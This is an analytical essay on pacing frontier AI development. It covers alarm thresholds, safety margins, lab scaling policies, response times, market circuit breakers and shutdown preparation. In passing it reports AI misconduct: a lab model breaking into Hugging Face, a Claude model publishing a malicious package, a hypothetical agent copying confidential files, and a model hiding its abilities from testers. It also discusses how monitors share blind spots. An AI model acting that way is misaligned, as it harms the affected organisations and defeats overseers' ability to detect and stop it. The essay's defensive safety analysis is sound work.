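AI companies often defend gradual release as a way for society to learn. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman accepted that the risks are real but said the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 supports him. The company's tests missed the model's flattery, but users' complaints led it to restore the old version within about five days of the first release. Releasing weaker models first also gives schools, companies and governments some practice before stronger ones arrive.

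This is a good argument for small steps, but not for taking them quickly. If a harm takes six months to become visible and a developer releases a new model every two months, it will have released three more models by the time anyone can see the harm from the first. People learn from gradual release only if they have time to respond to each step before the next one.

Public release also teaches people little about what happens inside a company. For example, ChatGPT's users could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, however careful they were. The argument is weakest for harms that are both sudden and permanent, because a developer can't use what it learns from a disaster to prevent that disaster. For such harms, a restricted trial is worthwhile only if it can't cause the disaster itself.

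### The people who cannot wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting also causes irreversible losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could develop cures for disease and ageing, which would come too late for anyone who dies during a delay.

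Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

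He then lets people choose when to launch. Safety research lowers the risk over time, but some people die while they wait. Suppose the risk starts at P₀ and falls to P₀·e^(−st) after t years, where s is the rate of safety progress. With Bostrom's figures, people alive today face a 1/40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1/1,400 chance after a successful one. Waiting a little longer raises their life expectancy as long as

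s × P > (1 − P)/40 − 1/1,400

where P is the current risk. If the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research lowers it by at least about two percentage points. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 4.8 years if s is 0.5 and 9.5 years if s is 0.1. If s is 0.02, people should launch at once, because they would die faster than the launch became safer. Bostrom likewise finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch.

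He expects the fastest progress on safety just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore often favours reaching that stage quickly, then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers a case where people can test the system as they make it safer. The best plan then has no fixed deployment date. People deploy early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Being able to decide after seeing the results is another form of option value.

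Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected mainly to its counting only the welfare of people now alive. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", argued that those people also care about other things, such as their children's lives and the survival of the world. Another reader pointed out that misused superintelligence could bring outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the moral view that counts only living people as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one.

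The best delay depends heavily on the moral view taken of whose losses count, even when the technology is the same. With a starting risk of 50% and s at 0.1, the best delay rises from 9.5 years to 39 if only humanity's survival matters and dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower the risk of extinction.

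Another reply accepts Bostrom's concern for people now alive but holds that they may not need superintelligence to live longer, since weaker AI systems could help develop medical treatments while people wait. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer delay. He calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. However, he thinks progress on extending life has been slow so far.

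Bostrom's argument also applies only to the step that would bring these benefits. It gives no reason to rush an internal coding agent or publish a model's weights, unless doing so would bring a cure sooner.

### A sudden jump after a delay

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that postponing superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe but leaves them exposed for longer to other threats that superintelligence might have prevented, such as engineered diseases. He also warns that delay can make the next step more dangerous by creating a *hardware overhang*, which builds up when computers keep improving while people hold back from using them for more powerful AI.

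Suppose a given budget buys twice as much computing power every two years, and governments ban developers from training larger models for six years. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model with eight times as much computing power for the same money. Without the ban, people would have used the intermediate models one by one and corrected some of their faults. Bostrom adds that better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause, and that a long enough pause could end with dangerous models running on consumers' computers.

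The best reply is to limit the speed of development after the delay as well. If developers can at most double their training computation each year, the eightfold increase takes at least three years instead of happening at once. People can then study each model before the next one arrives, as they would have without the delay. An adaptive speed limit already works this way, since the regulator decides how far to raise the cap in each period.

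Such a limit gets harder to enforce as hardware improves, because a secret project needs less money to exceed it. The regulator also can't stop researchers from thinking of better algorithms. A delay is therefore safer if people use it to improve their tests and shorten their response time, so they can cope with faster progress when the delay ends.

Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when they need to. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which would make the decision to wait irreversible. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless governments decide to extend it would keep more choices open.

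## Safety margins sized to the delay

A pause can come too early, but if people wait until the danger is plain, they will be too late. The usual compromise is to start responding at an *alarm threshold* set below the dangerous level. The *safety margin* is the distance between the two.

### Working back from the dangerous level

Suppose a developer measures how well its models can break into computer networks. The score is the number of hours a human expert would need for an intrusion that the developer's best model completes half the time. Security staff think a model becomes dangerous at 200 hours, and the score doubles every four months. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any measure that grows steadily.

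The developer tests every three months, which can add three months to the response time. Staff then need a month to run the test and write it up, half a month to decide and a month and a half to carry out the decision. Growth during these six months follows the overshoot formula, 2^(L/D). The test may also understate the true score, here by a factor of up to 1.5. Attackers with more time and better tools may get the model to complete intrusions twice as long as those it completed in testing.

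| Step | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous level | | 200 hours |
| Growth in the 3 months between tests | 1.68 | 119 hours |
| Growth in the 3 months from test to correction | 1.68 | 71 hours |
| Measurement error | 1.5 | 47 hours |
| Abilities the tests miss | 2 | 24 hours |

The alarm threshold is therefore 24 hours, about an eighth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model that scores just under 24 hours can already reach 71 hours when a skilled attacker uses it. Its successor can reach 119 hours by the next test and 200 hours by the time the correction takes effect.

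The allowance for missed abilities is the hardest to estimate. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a warning that no small team, however skilled, can find every ability in a model that internet users will find after its release, so developers need to set their thresholds to allow for this. Developers can also underestimate a model before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

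The threshold also depends on the planned response. If the response were a security upgrade that took 18 months, and development continued in the meantime, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 1.3 hours. A developer whose response is that slow should plan to stop development while it builds the safeguards.

### The same margin buys less time when progress accelerates

A margin from 24 to 200 hours covers about three doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the margin lasts about a year, with six months for the response and the rest for the two kinds of error. If the doubling time falls to two months while the threshold and response time stay the same, the margin lasts only six months. In the worst case, the correction would then take effect at 566 hours, almost three times the dangerous level.

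To restore the protection, the developer would have to lower the alarm threshold to about 8 hours before the faster growth began. Otherwise, its models might already have passed the new threshold. So a developer that expects AI to speed up its research should calculate the margin from the doubling time it expects during the response, not the one it measured last year.

### Testing intervals and compute buffers in 2023 and 2024

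Early safety policies mostly measured these distances in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for a given result, the same amount of computing power counts as twice as much effective compute.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also set a sixfold buffer between the level that triggered a response and the dangerous level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It called for an adequate safety buffer but gave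 no number.

How long did a sixfold buffer last? In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company illustrates normal progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, the buffer lasts

12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 9.8 months

Testing every three months uses up three months of the 9.8-month buffer, which leaves 6.8 months to run the test, decide and act. If progress is twice as fast, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, the buffer lasts 4.9 months and leaves only 1.9 months for those steps.

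Tests scheduled by growth in effective compute, however, automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. A fourfold increase takes 7.6 months at the normal rate and 3.8 months at the doubled rate. It therefore makes sense to schedule tests by growth in capability, but to size the safety margin by the time people need to respond.

Both kinds of rule assume that abilities grow smoothly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A similarly important ability could appear within a threefold increase, so OpenAI's shorter interval seemed wiser than Anthropic's, provided OpenAI could keep to it.

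In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements after training, and kept the fourfold rule. It said the three-month interval had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

The first change involves a trade-off. In the network example, testing every six months instead of every three multiplies the growth by another 1.68. That is worthwhile only if the better tests reduce the combined allowance for errors and missed abilities from 3 to less than 1.8. The second change is harder to justify. Uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to widen it, or at least to publish a provisional figure, since dropping the number doesn't remove the need for a margin.

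### What the rules required in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, has no fixed compute interval for tests and no numerical buffer. Its main schedule is for publication: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months."

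Each report covers models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. An internal model deployed just after that date might therefore not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic shortens this delay for internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. It must publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that it has such a model. As with incident-reporting deadlines, the 30 days begin only when the developer reaches that conclusion.

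The policy also has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if both of these conditions held:

- It observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
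- The automation of research is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Because the policy says "expects", Anthropic can act on a forecast, which could give it time to respond before the doubling happens. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead to forecast. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements. In July, it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

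Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic then commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, though these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic does promise to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

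Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it makes the response to an alarm depend on what other companies do. thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise.

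OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with a High level of dangerous capability, and also during development for those at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results for its upcoming Astra model were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and began taking precautions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By acting on the uncertain result, OpenAI started its precautions 25 days before it published that conclusion. It was right not to require proof of danger first, since a developer that waits for its tests to confirm the danger has no allowance for measurement error.

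After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made continuous monitoring mandatory for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. It shortens the testing interval from months to minutes for misbehaviour that the monitors can recognise, but it doesn't measure what a model could do if it tried.

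OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called this an early guideline and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage", where the stages are research, employee use and release to outsiders.

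A review at each stage prevents a model from spreading before anyone has checked it. It does less to limit growth within the research stage, where the Hugging Face breach began. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules also commit OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published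 perplexity values, because they come from its internal code. If better reasoning doubled what a model could do without changing its perplexity, it would use up one doubling of the safety margin, and the other tests would have to detect it.

Both companies now rely mostly on case-by-case arguments about safety, which lets them consider evidence that a fixed number would not reflect. But unless they state a margin and a response time, outsiders can't calculate whether the margin covers the response time.

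### An alarm for the speed of progress

Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought proposed an alarm based on the pace of progress instead of on what a model can do. In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note, he considers *software progress*, the improvement that comes without extra computing power. He measures it by how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls.

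Davidson sets the dangerous level at AI that makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability had been halving every year, it would then halve every four months, falling eightfold in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year on the same chips, but starting from a much more capable system. He thinks such a speed-up would require AI to automate over 75% of research tasks, and that progress might soon become even faster.

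His first warning sign is three years' worth of software progress within 18 months, twice the old pace, plausibly because of AI. The long window makes a false alarm from a lucky run of discoveries less likely. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's worth within six months is enough. Developers would measure progress every two months and pause if they saw the sign, unless they already had strong protective measures, such as security that can keep out a foreign government and outside approval of major decisions.

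The weakness of this alarm is that an average lags behind the current speed when the speed is rising. Let m be the current speed as a multiple of the old pace, and suppose it doubles every 12 months. The average over the last W years is then

average = m × (1 − 2^(−W)) / (W × ln 2)

For an 18-month window (W = 1.5), the average is 0.62m, so it reaches 2 only when m is about 3.2, past the dangerous level of 3. For a six-month window, the average is 0.845m and reaches 2 when m is about 2.37. The speed then takes 12 × log₂(3/2.37), or about four months, to reach 3.

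In the table, the speed starts at 1 and the times exclude the measurement interval, which can delay both alarms by up to two months. In the worst case, the 18-month alarm would come when the speed was already 3.6, while the six-month alarm would come at 2.7 and leave about two months to respond. How well either alarm works depends on how quickly progress accelerates.

| Speed doubles every | 18-month average reaches 2 at a speed of | Warning before 3 | 6-month average reaches 2 at a speed of | Warning before 3 |
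|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.6 | 5.4 months | 2.2 | 11 months |
| 12 months | 3.2 | None (1.2 months late) | 2.4 | 4.1 months |
| 6 months | 4.6 | None (3.7 months late) | 2.8 | 0.7 months |

Davidson's main alarm therefore works if progress accelerates slowly. If the speed of progress doubles every year, lowering the alarm's threshold from 2 to about 1.5 could let an 18-month window give the same four months' warning as the shorter window. But a run of ordinary good luck would then be more likely to set off the alarm.

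The six-month alarm is also difficult because the developer must first establish that AI is very probably the cause. Davidson suggests testing this with staff surveys and randomised trials in which some employees work without AI. METR's small team took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's speed-up, longer than the two months available. Developers could avoid this delay by running the trials continuously, as Davidson recommends, or by pausing before they know the cause. He proposes such a temporary pause for the 18-month alarm, but it is more necessary for the six-month one.

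METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure is an average, so the current speed may be different. If the speed jumped to 1.9 that month and then held steady, it was still 1.9 a year later. If it instead doubled over the year, the same average would mean a current speed of 2.6. The index doesn't measure software progress alone, so neither figure measures how close Anthropic is to Davidson's limit. The estimate is also too uncertain to show whether the pace has passed 2.

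Davidson knew that his first sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so he added a second. Developers would test whether a model can carry out many AI research tasks by itself. For example, they might use ten tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them won't speed up research much. The test doesn't have to measure the speed-up accurately, as long as a model that could triple the pace is very unlikely to fail it. This sign avoids the lag because it measures what a new model can do before the model has changed the pace of research, but it depends on choosing the right tasks.

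### When nobody knows where the danger starts

All these calculations assume a known dangerous level, but nobody knows that level for the worst risks. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher (2025), who worked on a proposed treaty with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows that the edge gets closer every second but not how far away it is. Scher concludes that developers should stop now or soon.

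People can set a margin without knowing the dangerous level if they can at least give a range for it. In the network example, suppose the dangerous level is somewhere between 50 and 3,200 hours. That range covers six doublings, and suppose each is equally likely to contain the dangerous level. If the first doubling does no harm, the chance that the second reaches the dangerous level rises from one in six to one in five. If the second is also harmless, the chance for the third is one in four, so a good record so far doesn't justify less caution.

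If the developer accepts a 5% chance of crossing the line before a correction takes effect, the score may rise no more than 0.3 doublings into the range, to about 62 hours. If the response takes six months, the alarm has to sound at 22 hours, or at about 7 hours with the allowances for measurement error and missed abilities. If the line is actually at 3,200 hours, even the 22-hour alarm will have come almost two years earlier than necessary.

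A driver in fog can keep going, though, if he slows down enough to stop within the distance he can see. For a developer, tests are the equivalent of visibility. If they reliably reveal a danger one doubling before it arrives, development can continue as long as the whole response takes less time than one doubling. If they reveal it only after it has arrived, no speed is safe, and Scher is right. His conclusion is therefore strongest for dangers with no measurable early signs, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers, and weaker for dangers that build up through simpler skills, as many cyberattacks do.

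### False alarms

Wide margins can trigger an alarm too early. In the original example, the allowances for error and missed abilities divide the threshold by three, from 71 hours to 24. If the tests were right, an alarm at 71 hours would have been early enough, and the actual alarm comes more than six months too soon. A developer that pauses for all that time loses ground to its competitors, and its managers may ignore the next alarm.

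Even a good alarm may be false most of the time. If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. An alarm that is right once in 20 times would still prevent five times as much harm as its pauses cause. But staff would remember the 19 pauses that seemed pointless, and critics could cite them.

Strict rules can also take effort away from more useful safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. He is judging his own reform, but his view fits Anthropic's experience with three-month tests.

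Developers can keep a wide margin and pause less often by responding to the first alarm with measures less disruptive than a pause. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones and starts with low-cost tests. In the network example, a score of 24 hours might lead only to monthly tests, a closer search for missed abilities and preparations for a shutdown.

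Suppose these steps cut the time from test to correction from three months to one and a half, the measurement error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2 and the allowance for missed abilities from 2 to 1.5. Growth over the two and a half months between the last reassuring test and the correction is then a factor of 1.54, and the threshold for a pause becomes

200 / (1.54 × 1.2 × 1.5) ≈ 72 hours

The developer can keep working for about six months longer than if it had paused at 24 hours, with the same protection in the worst case. If the preparations fail or take too long, it has to return to the lower threshold. It should therefore set a deadline for the preparations and pause if they aren't complete by then.

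## Shortening the response

Halving the response time limits the overshoot exactly as much as doubling the doubling time, because the formula depends only on their ratio, L/D. Faster response is therefore the main alternative to slower development. It also lets a developer set a higher alarm threshold. In the network example, cutting the total response time from six months to three would raise the threshold from 24 hours to 40.

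### What each measure shortens

Suppose an AI agent starts copying confidential files at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Nobody looks at its records until managers arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday. They take six hours to agree on a shutdown, and engineers need another ten hours to find and stop every copy of the agent. The company then adds four measures, one after another.

| Measures in place | Detection delay | Decision delay | Correction delay | Response time |
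|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 71 hours |
| Automatic alarm | 55 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 71 hours |
| And a rule agreed in advance | 55 hours | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 65 hours |
| And authority for the engineer on duty | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| And a rehearsed shutdown | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

The alarm alone saves no time. It reaches the engineer on night duty within five minutes, but he isn't authorized to stop the agent, and the managers who are don't hear of it until Monday. With a rule such as "stop any agent that copies files outside its project", the managers no longer have to debate what to do, but the response still waits until Monday. Authorizing the engineer to apply the rule himself removes that wait. Nearly all the remaining time is correction delay, which only drills shorten, by teaching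 staff where the copies run and which passwords they need.

Each measure leaves gaps. Alarms and rules cover only what their designers foresaw. An engineer with authority may still hesitate if managers blamed a colleague for the last false alarm. A rehearsed shutdown stops the agent but doesn't retrieve the files.

A company can also let software detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out, as PyPI did when it removed a Claude model's malicious package after about an hour. Financial markets have much more experience with automatic stops, and official investigators have documented how some of these stops performed.

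### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, investigated. Their staff published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of that report.

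At 2:32 p.m., a large mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought contracts and resold them, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

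By 2:45, the market was moving too fast for people to follow. In 14 seconds, automated traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. The CFTC's chairman, Gensler (2010), explained in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* that the software pauses trading when the last price would set off a chain of automatic orders that would push the price out of a set range, here six points either way.

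During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange and has an interest in the pause looking good, the price then rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%, in three minutes. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The pause seems to have broken the feedback loop without removing the original cause, which nobody knew yet. The investigators took nearly five months to publish their explanation.

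Individual shares fared worse. The fall in prices set off many trading firms' own automatic pauses at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and many withdrew completely. With hardly any buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Each pause protected the firm that used it but took a buyer out of the market. The SEC's chairman warned that September that such pauses can remove major traders just when prices are most unstable.

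After the close, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. This reversed the most absurd results, but the prospect of cancellations had also helped drive traders away. A firm that bought shares from one customer and sold them to another could end up with an unwanted position if the exchanges cancelled only one of the trades. People can rely on reversal only if they know beforehand which actions it will cover.

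### The trading halts that followed

In June 2010, regulators and exchanges introduced a trading pause of at least five minutes for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later extended it to more shares. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) supported these pauses but listed their drawbacks. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, the trade that triggered it still went through, and nobody could trade the share for five minutes even if buyers had already returned.

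The committee recommended adding a milder stop. Exchanges would first refuse trades outside a price band, and pause all trading only if normal trading didn't soon resume. Developers could do the same with an AI agent, first blocking a suspicious type of action and stopping the whole agent only if the problem continued.

A stop also has to last long enough for the responders to act. The committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall, since only other programs can react that fast, and it suggested a longer second pause if the first didn't bring buyers back. Some of the older market-wide halts were too long. They lasted two hours, partly because the New York Stock Exchange had needed that long to reopen when the rules were new in 1987. The older rules also didn't trigger a halt for a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m., and the futures price in the flash crash hit bottom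 at 2:45.

Trading halts can't supply missing information. On 24 August 2015, many shares were not yet trading when investors began selling funds that held them, so it was hard to tell what the funds were worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that price swings set off 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly such funds. One adviser had placed orders to sell if prices fell by 15%, but he sold only after losses of 30%. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts that day.

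### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lacked an automatic stop where it most needed one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers in late July 2012 but missed the eighth. That server still held old code that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. When the market opened on 1 August, the server turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

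From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails about the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, and their monitoring tool lagged under the load. Knight had given its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began making the same error.

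The positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that nothing enforced, and they eventually reached about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second and $200 million in about 80 seconds. An automatic stop at $200 million would have cut the loss to about $14 million if losses had stayed in proportion to the positions. A very low limit might have blocked legitimate trades, since the account also held positions from other sources.

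An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's staff had reviewed the company's controls, largely by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, and concluded that the company complied. In that review, they never considered what would happen if this system malfunctioned. A drill with a deliberately faulty server could have led them to consider it.

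Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. A web engineer argued in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the SEC's document cannot serve as a post-mortem. The objection is fair when applied to the emails, because it is easy to see afterwards which ones mattered. It doesn't weaken the argument for an enforced limit, which would have worked without anyone understanding the fault.

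### When no answer arrives in time

Two robotics studies from 2026 show that AI models can be too slow for quick safety decisions. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four language models as controllers for a humanoid robot working near people, mostly using text commands and artificial sensor readings. One rule required the robot to stop when its camera disconnected, and the test allowed 500 milliseconds for this.

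The three cloud-based models typically took 3.7 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command. A robot walking at one metre per second would cover four to six metres in that time. A small model running on a local computer took 1.3 to 1.8 seconds, which was still about three times too long. With the full conversation history, it also broke the safety rules 156 times in five sessions, compared with 0 to 19 times for the cloud-based models. One model got stuck calling the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive.

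These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster, but a certified emergency stop reacts within milliseconds. Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving urgent stops to simple, predictable software and using language models for slower judgements, such as how to hand someone a sharp tool.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens when a self-driving model misses its deadline. In simulation, the car repeated its last command whenever a new plan was late. With a deadline of 500 milliseconds, the model SimLingo kept driving on old commands and collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Another model, ORION, took about a second per plan, so it missed every deadline and never left the start. In these tests, repeating the last command was dangerous only when the car was already moving.

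Outdated camera images harmed driving less than outdated commands. When the camera picture froze for up to a few seconds but SimLingo kept planning with the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed close to their normal rate. On a real vehicle travelling at up to four metres per second, one model completed all six trips when the researchers delayed its plans by an extra half second or one second. When they added two seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

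The road tests also showed that response times are easy to underestimate. One model computed a plan in 1.03 seconds, within the 1.2-second deadline, but the whole process from camera image to finished plan took 1.50 seconds. The model completed none of its five trips on the test route.

Designers therefore need to decide in advance what a system will do if nobody responds. A car on a quiet street can slow down and stop, but an aircraft needs a simple autopilot to take over. An AI training run can save a checkpoint and pause with little loss. A developer could make permission for each run expire after 12 hours unless someone renewed it. If the monitoring failed or nobody answered the phone, the run would continue for 12 hours at most. Renewals would help only if people checked the run before granting them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms also makes a pause the default.

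### Preparing to stop AI systems

To stop a model quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every running copy and a way to cut off each one without the model being able to interfere. It also needs staff on duty at all hours who have the authority to stop the model, and backups for customers such as hospitals that depend on it. The developers' changes in 2026 mostly shorten the earlier delays. OpenAI's continuous monitoring reduces detection delay, its 30-minute rule reduces decision delay, and Hugging Face's new alarms reach staff at weekends. None of these changes would have made it much easier to find the last copy of the model that OpenAI shut down in July.

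If a model has spread beyond its developer's computers, the developer has no authority to switch off the other machines running it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have studied how governments could prepare to detect such emergencies, alert the right officials and contain the system. A government has to decide who may order a data centre to shut down, how officials can reach its operators at night and what happens to the other services running there. It can make these decisions without knowing which model will fail or when.

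Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Aaron Scher, propose an international "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development. Governments would need to know where large numbers of advanced chips are and be able to verify that their owners had stopped using them for forbidden work. Building this capacity doesn't commit anyone to using it, so the option is valuable even to people who oppose a halt today. Governments could also misuse it, for example to shut down a political opponent's services. It would do little to stop people from running published model weights on ordinary computers.

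### Shared faults and false alarms

An automatic responder may have the same fault as the system it watches. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, at least 5% get past both, and adding a third monitor with the same blind spot hardly helps. Two models from the same developer could easily share a blind spot, and a monitor descended from a flawed model may inherit its flaw.

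Developers can reduce this risk by combining AI monitors with simpler limits, such as a cap on how much data an agent may send out in an hour. Applying such a cap takes no judgement, and the same would have been true of an enforced position limit at Knight. Staff should also test responders under heavy load, since Knight's monitoring tool gave inaccurate reports when the company needed it.

The cost of false alarms depends largely on how long each stop lasts. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing a run on 20,000 chips for half an hour costs about $20,000, so nearly 50 such pauses cost as much as one lost day. That favours short automatic pauses which people then extend or lift. Stopping a service that customers use costs far more, and if the stop is easily triggered, attackers could shut the service down by setting off the alarm.

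### Institutions that stay slow

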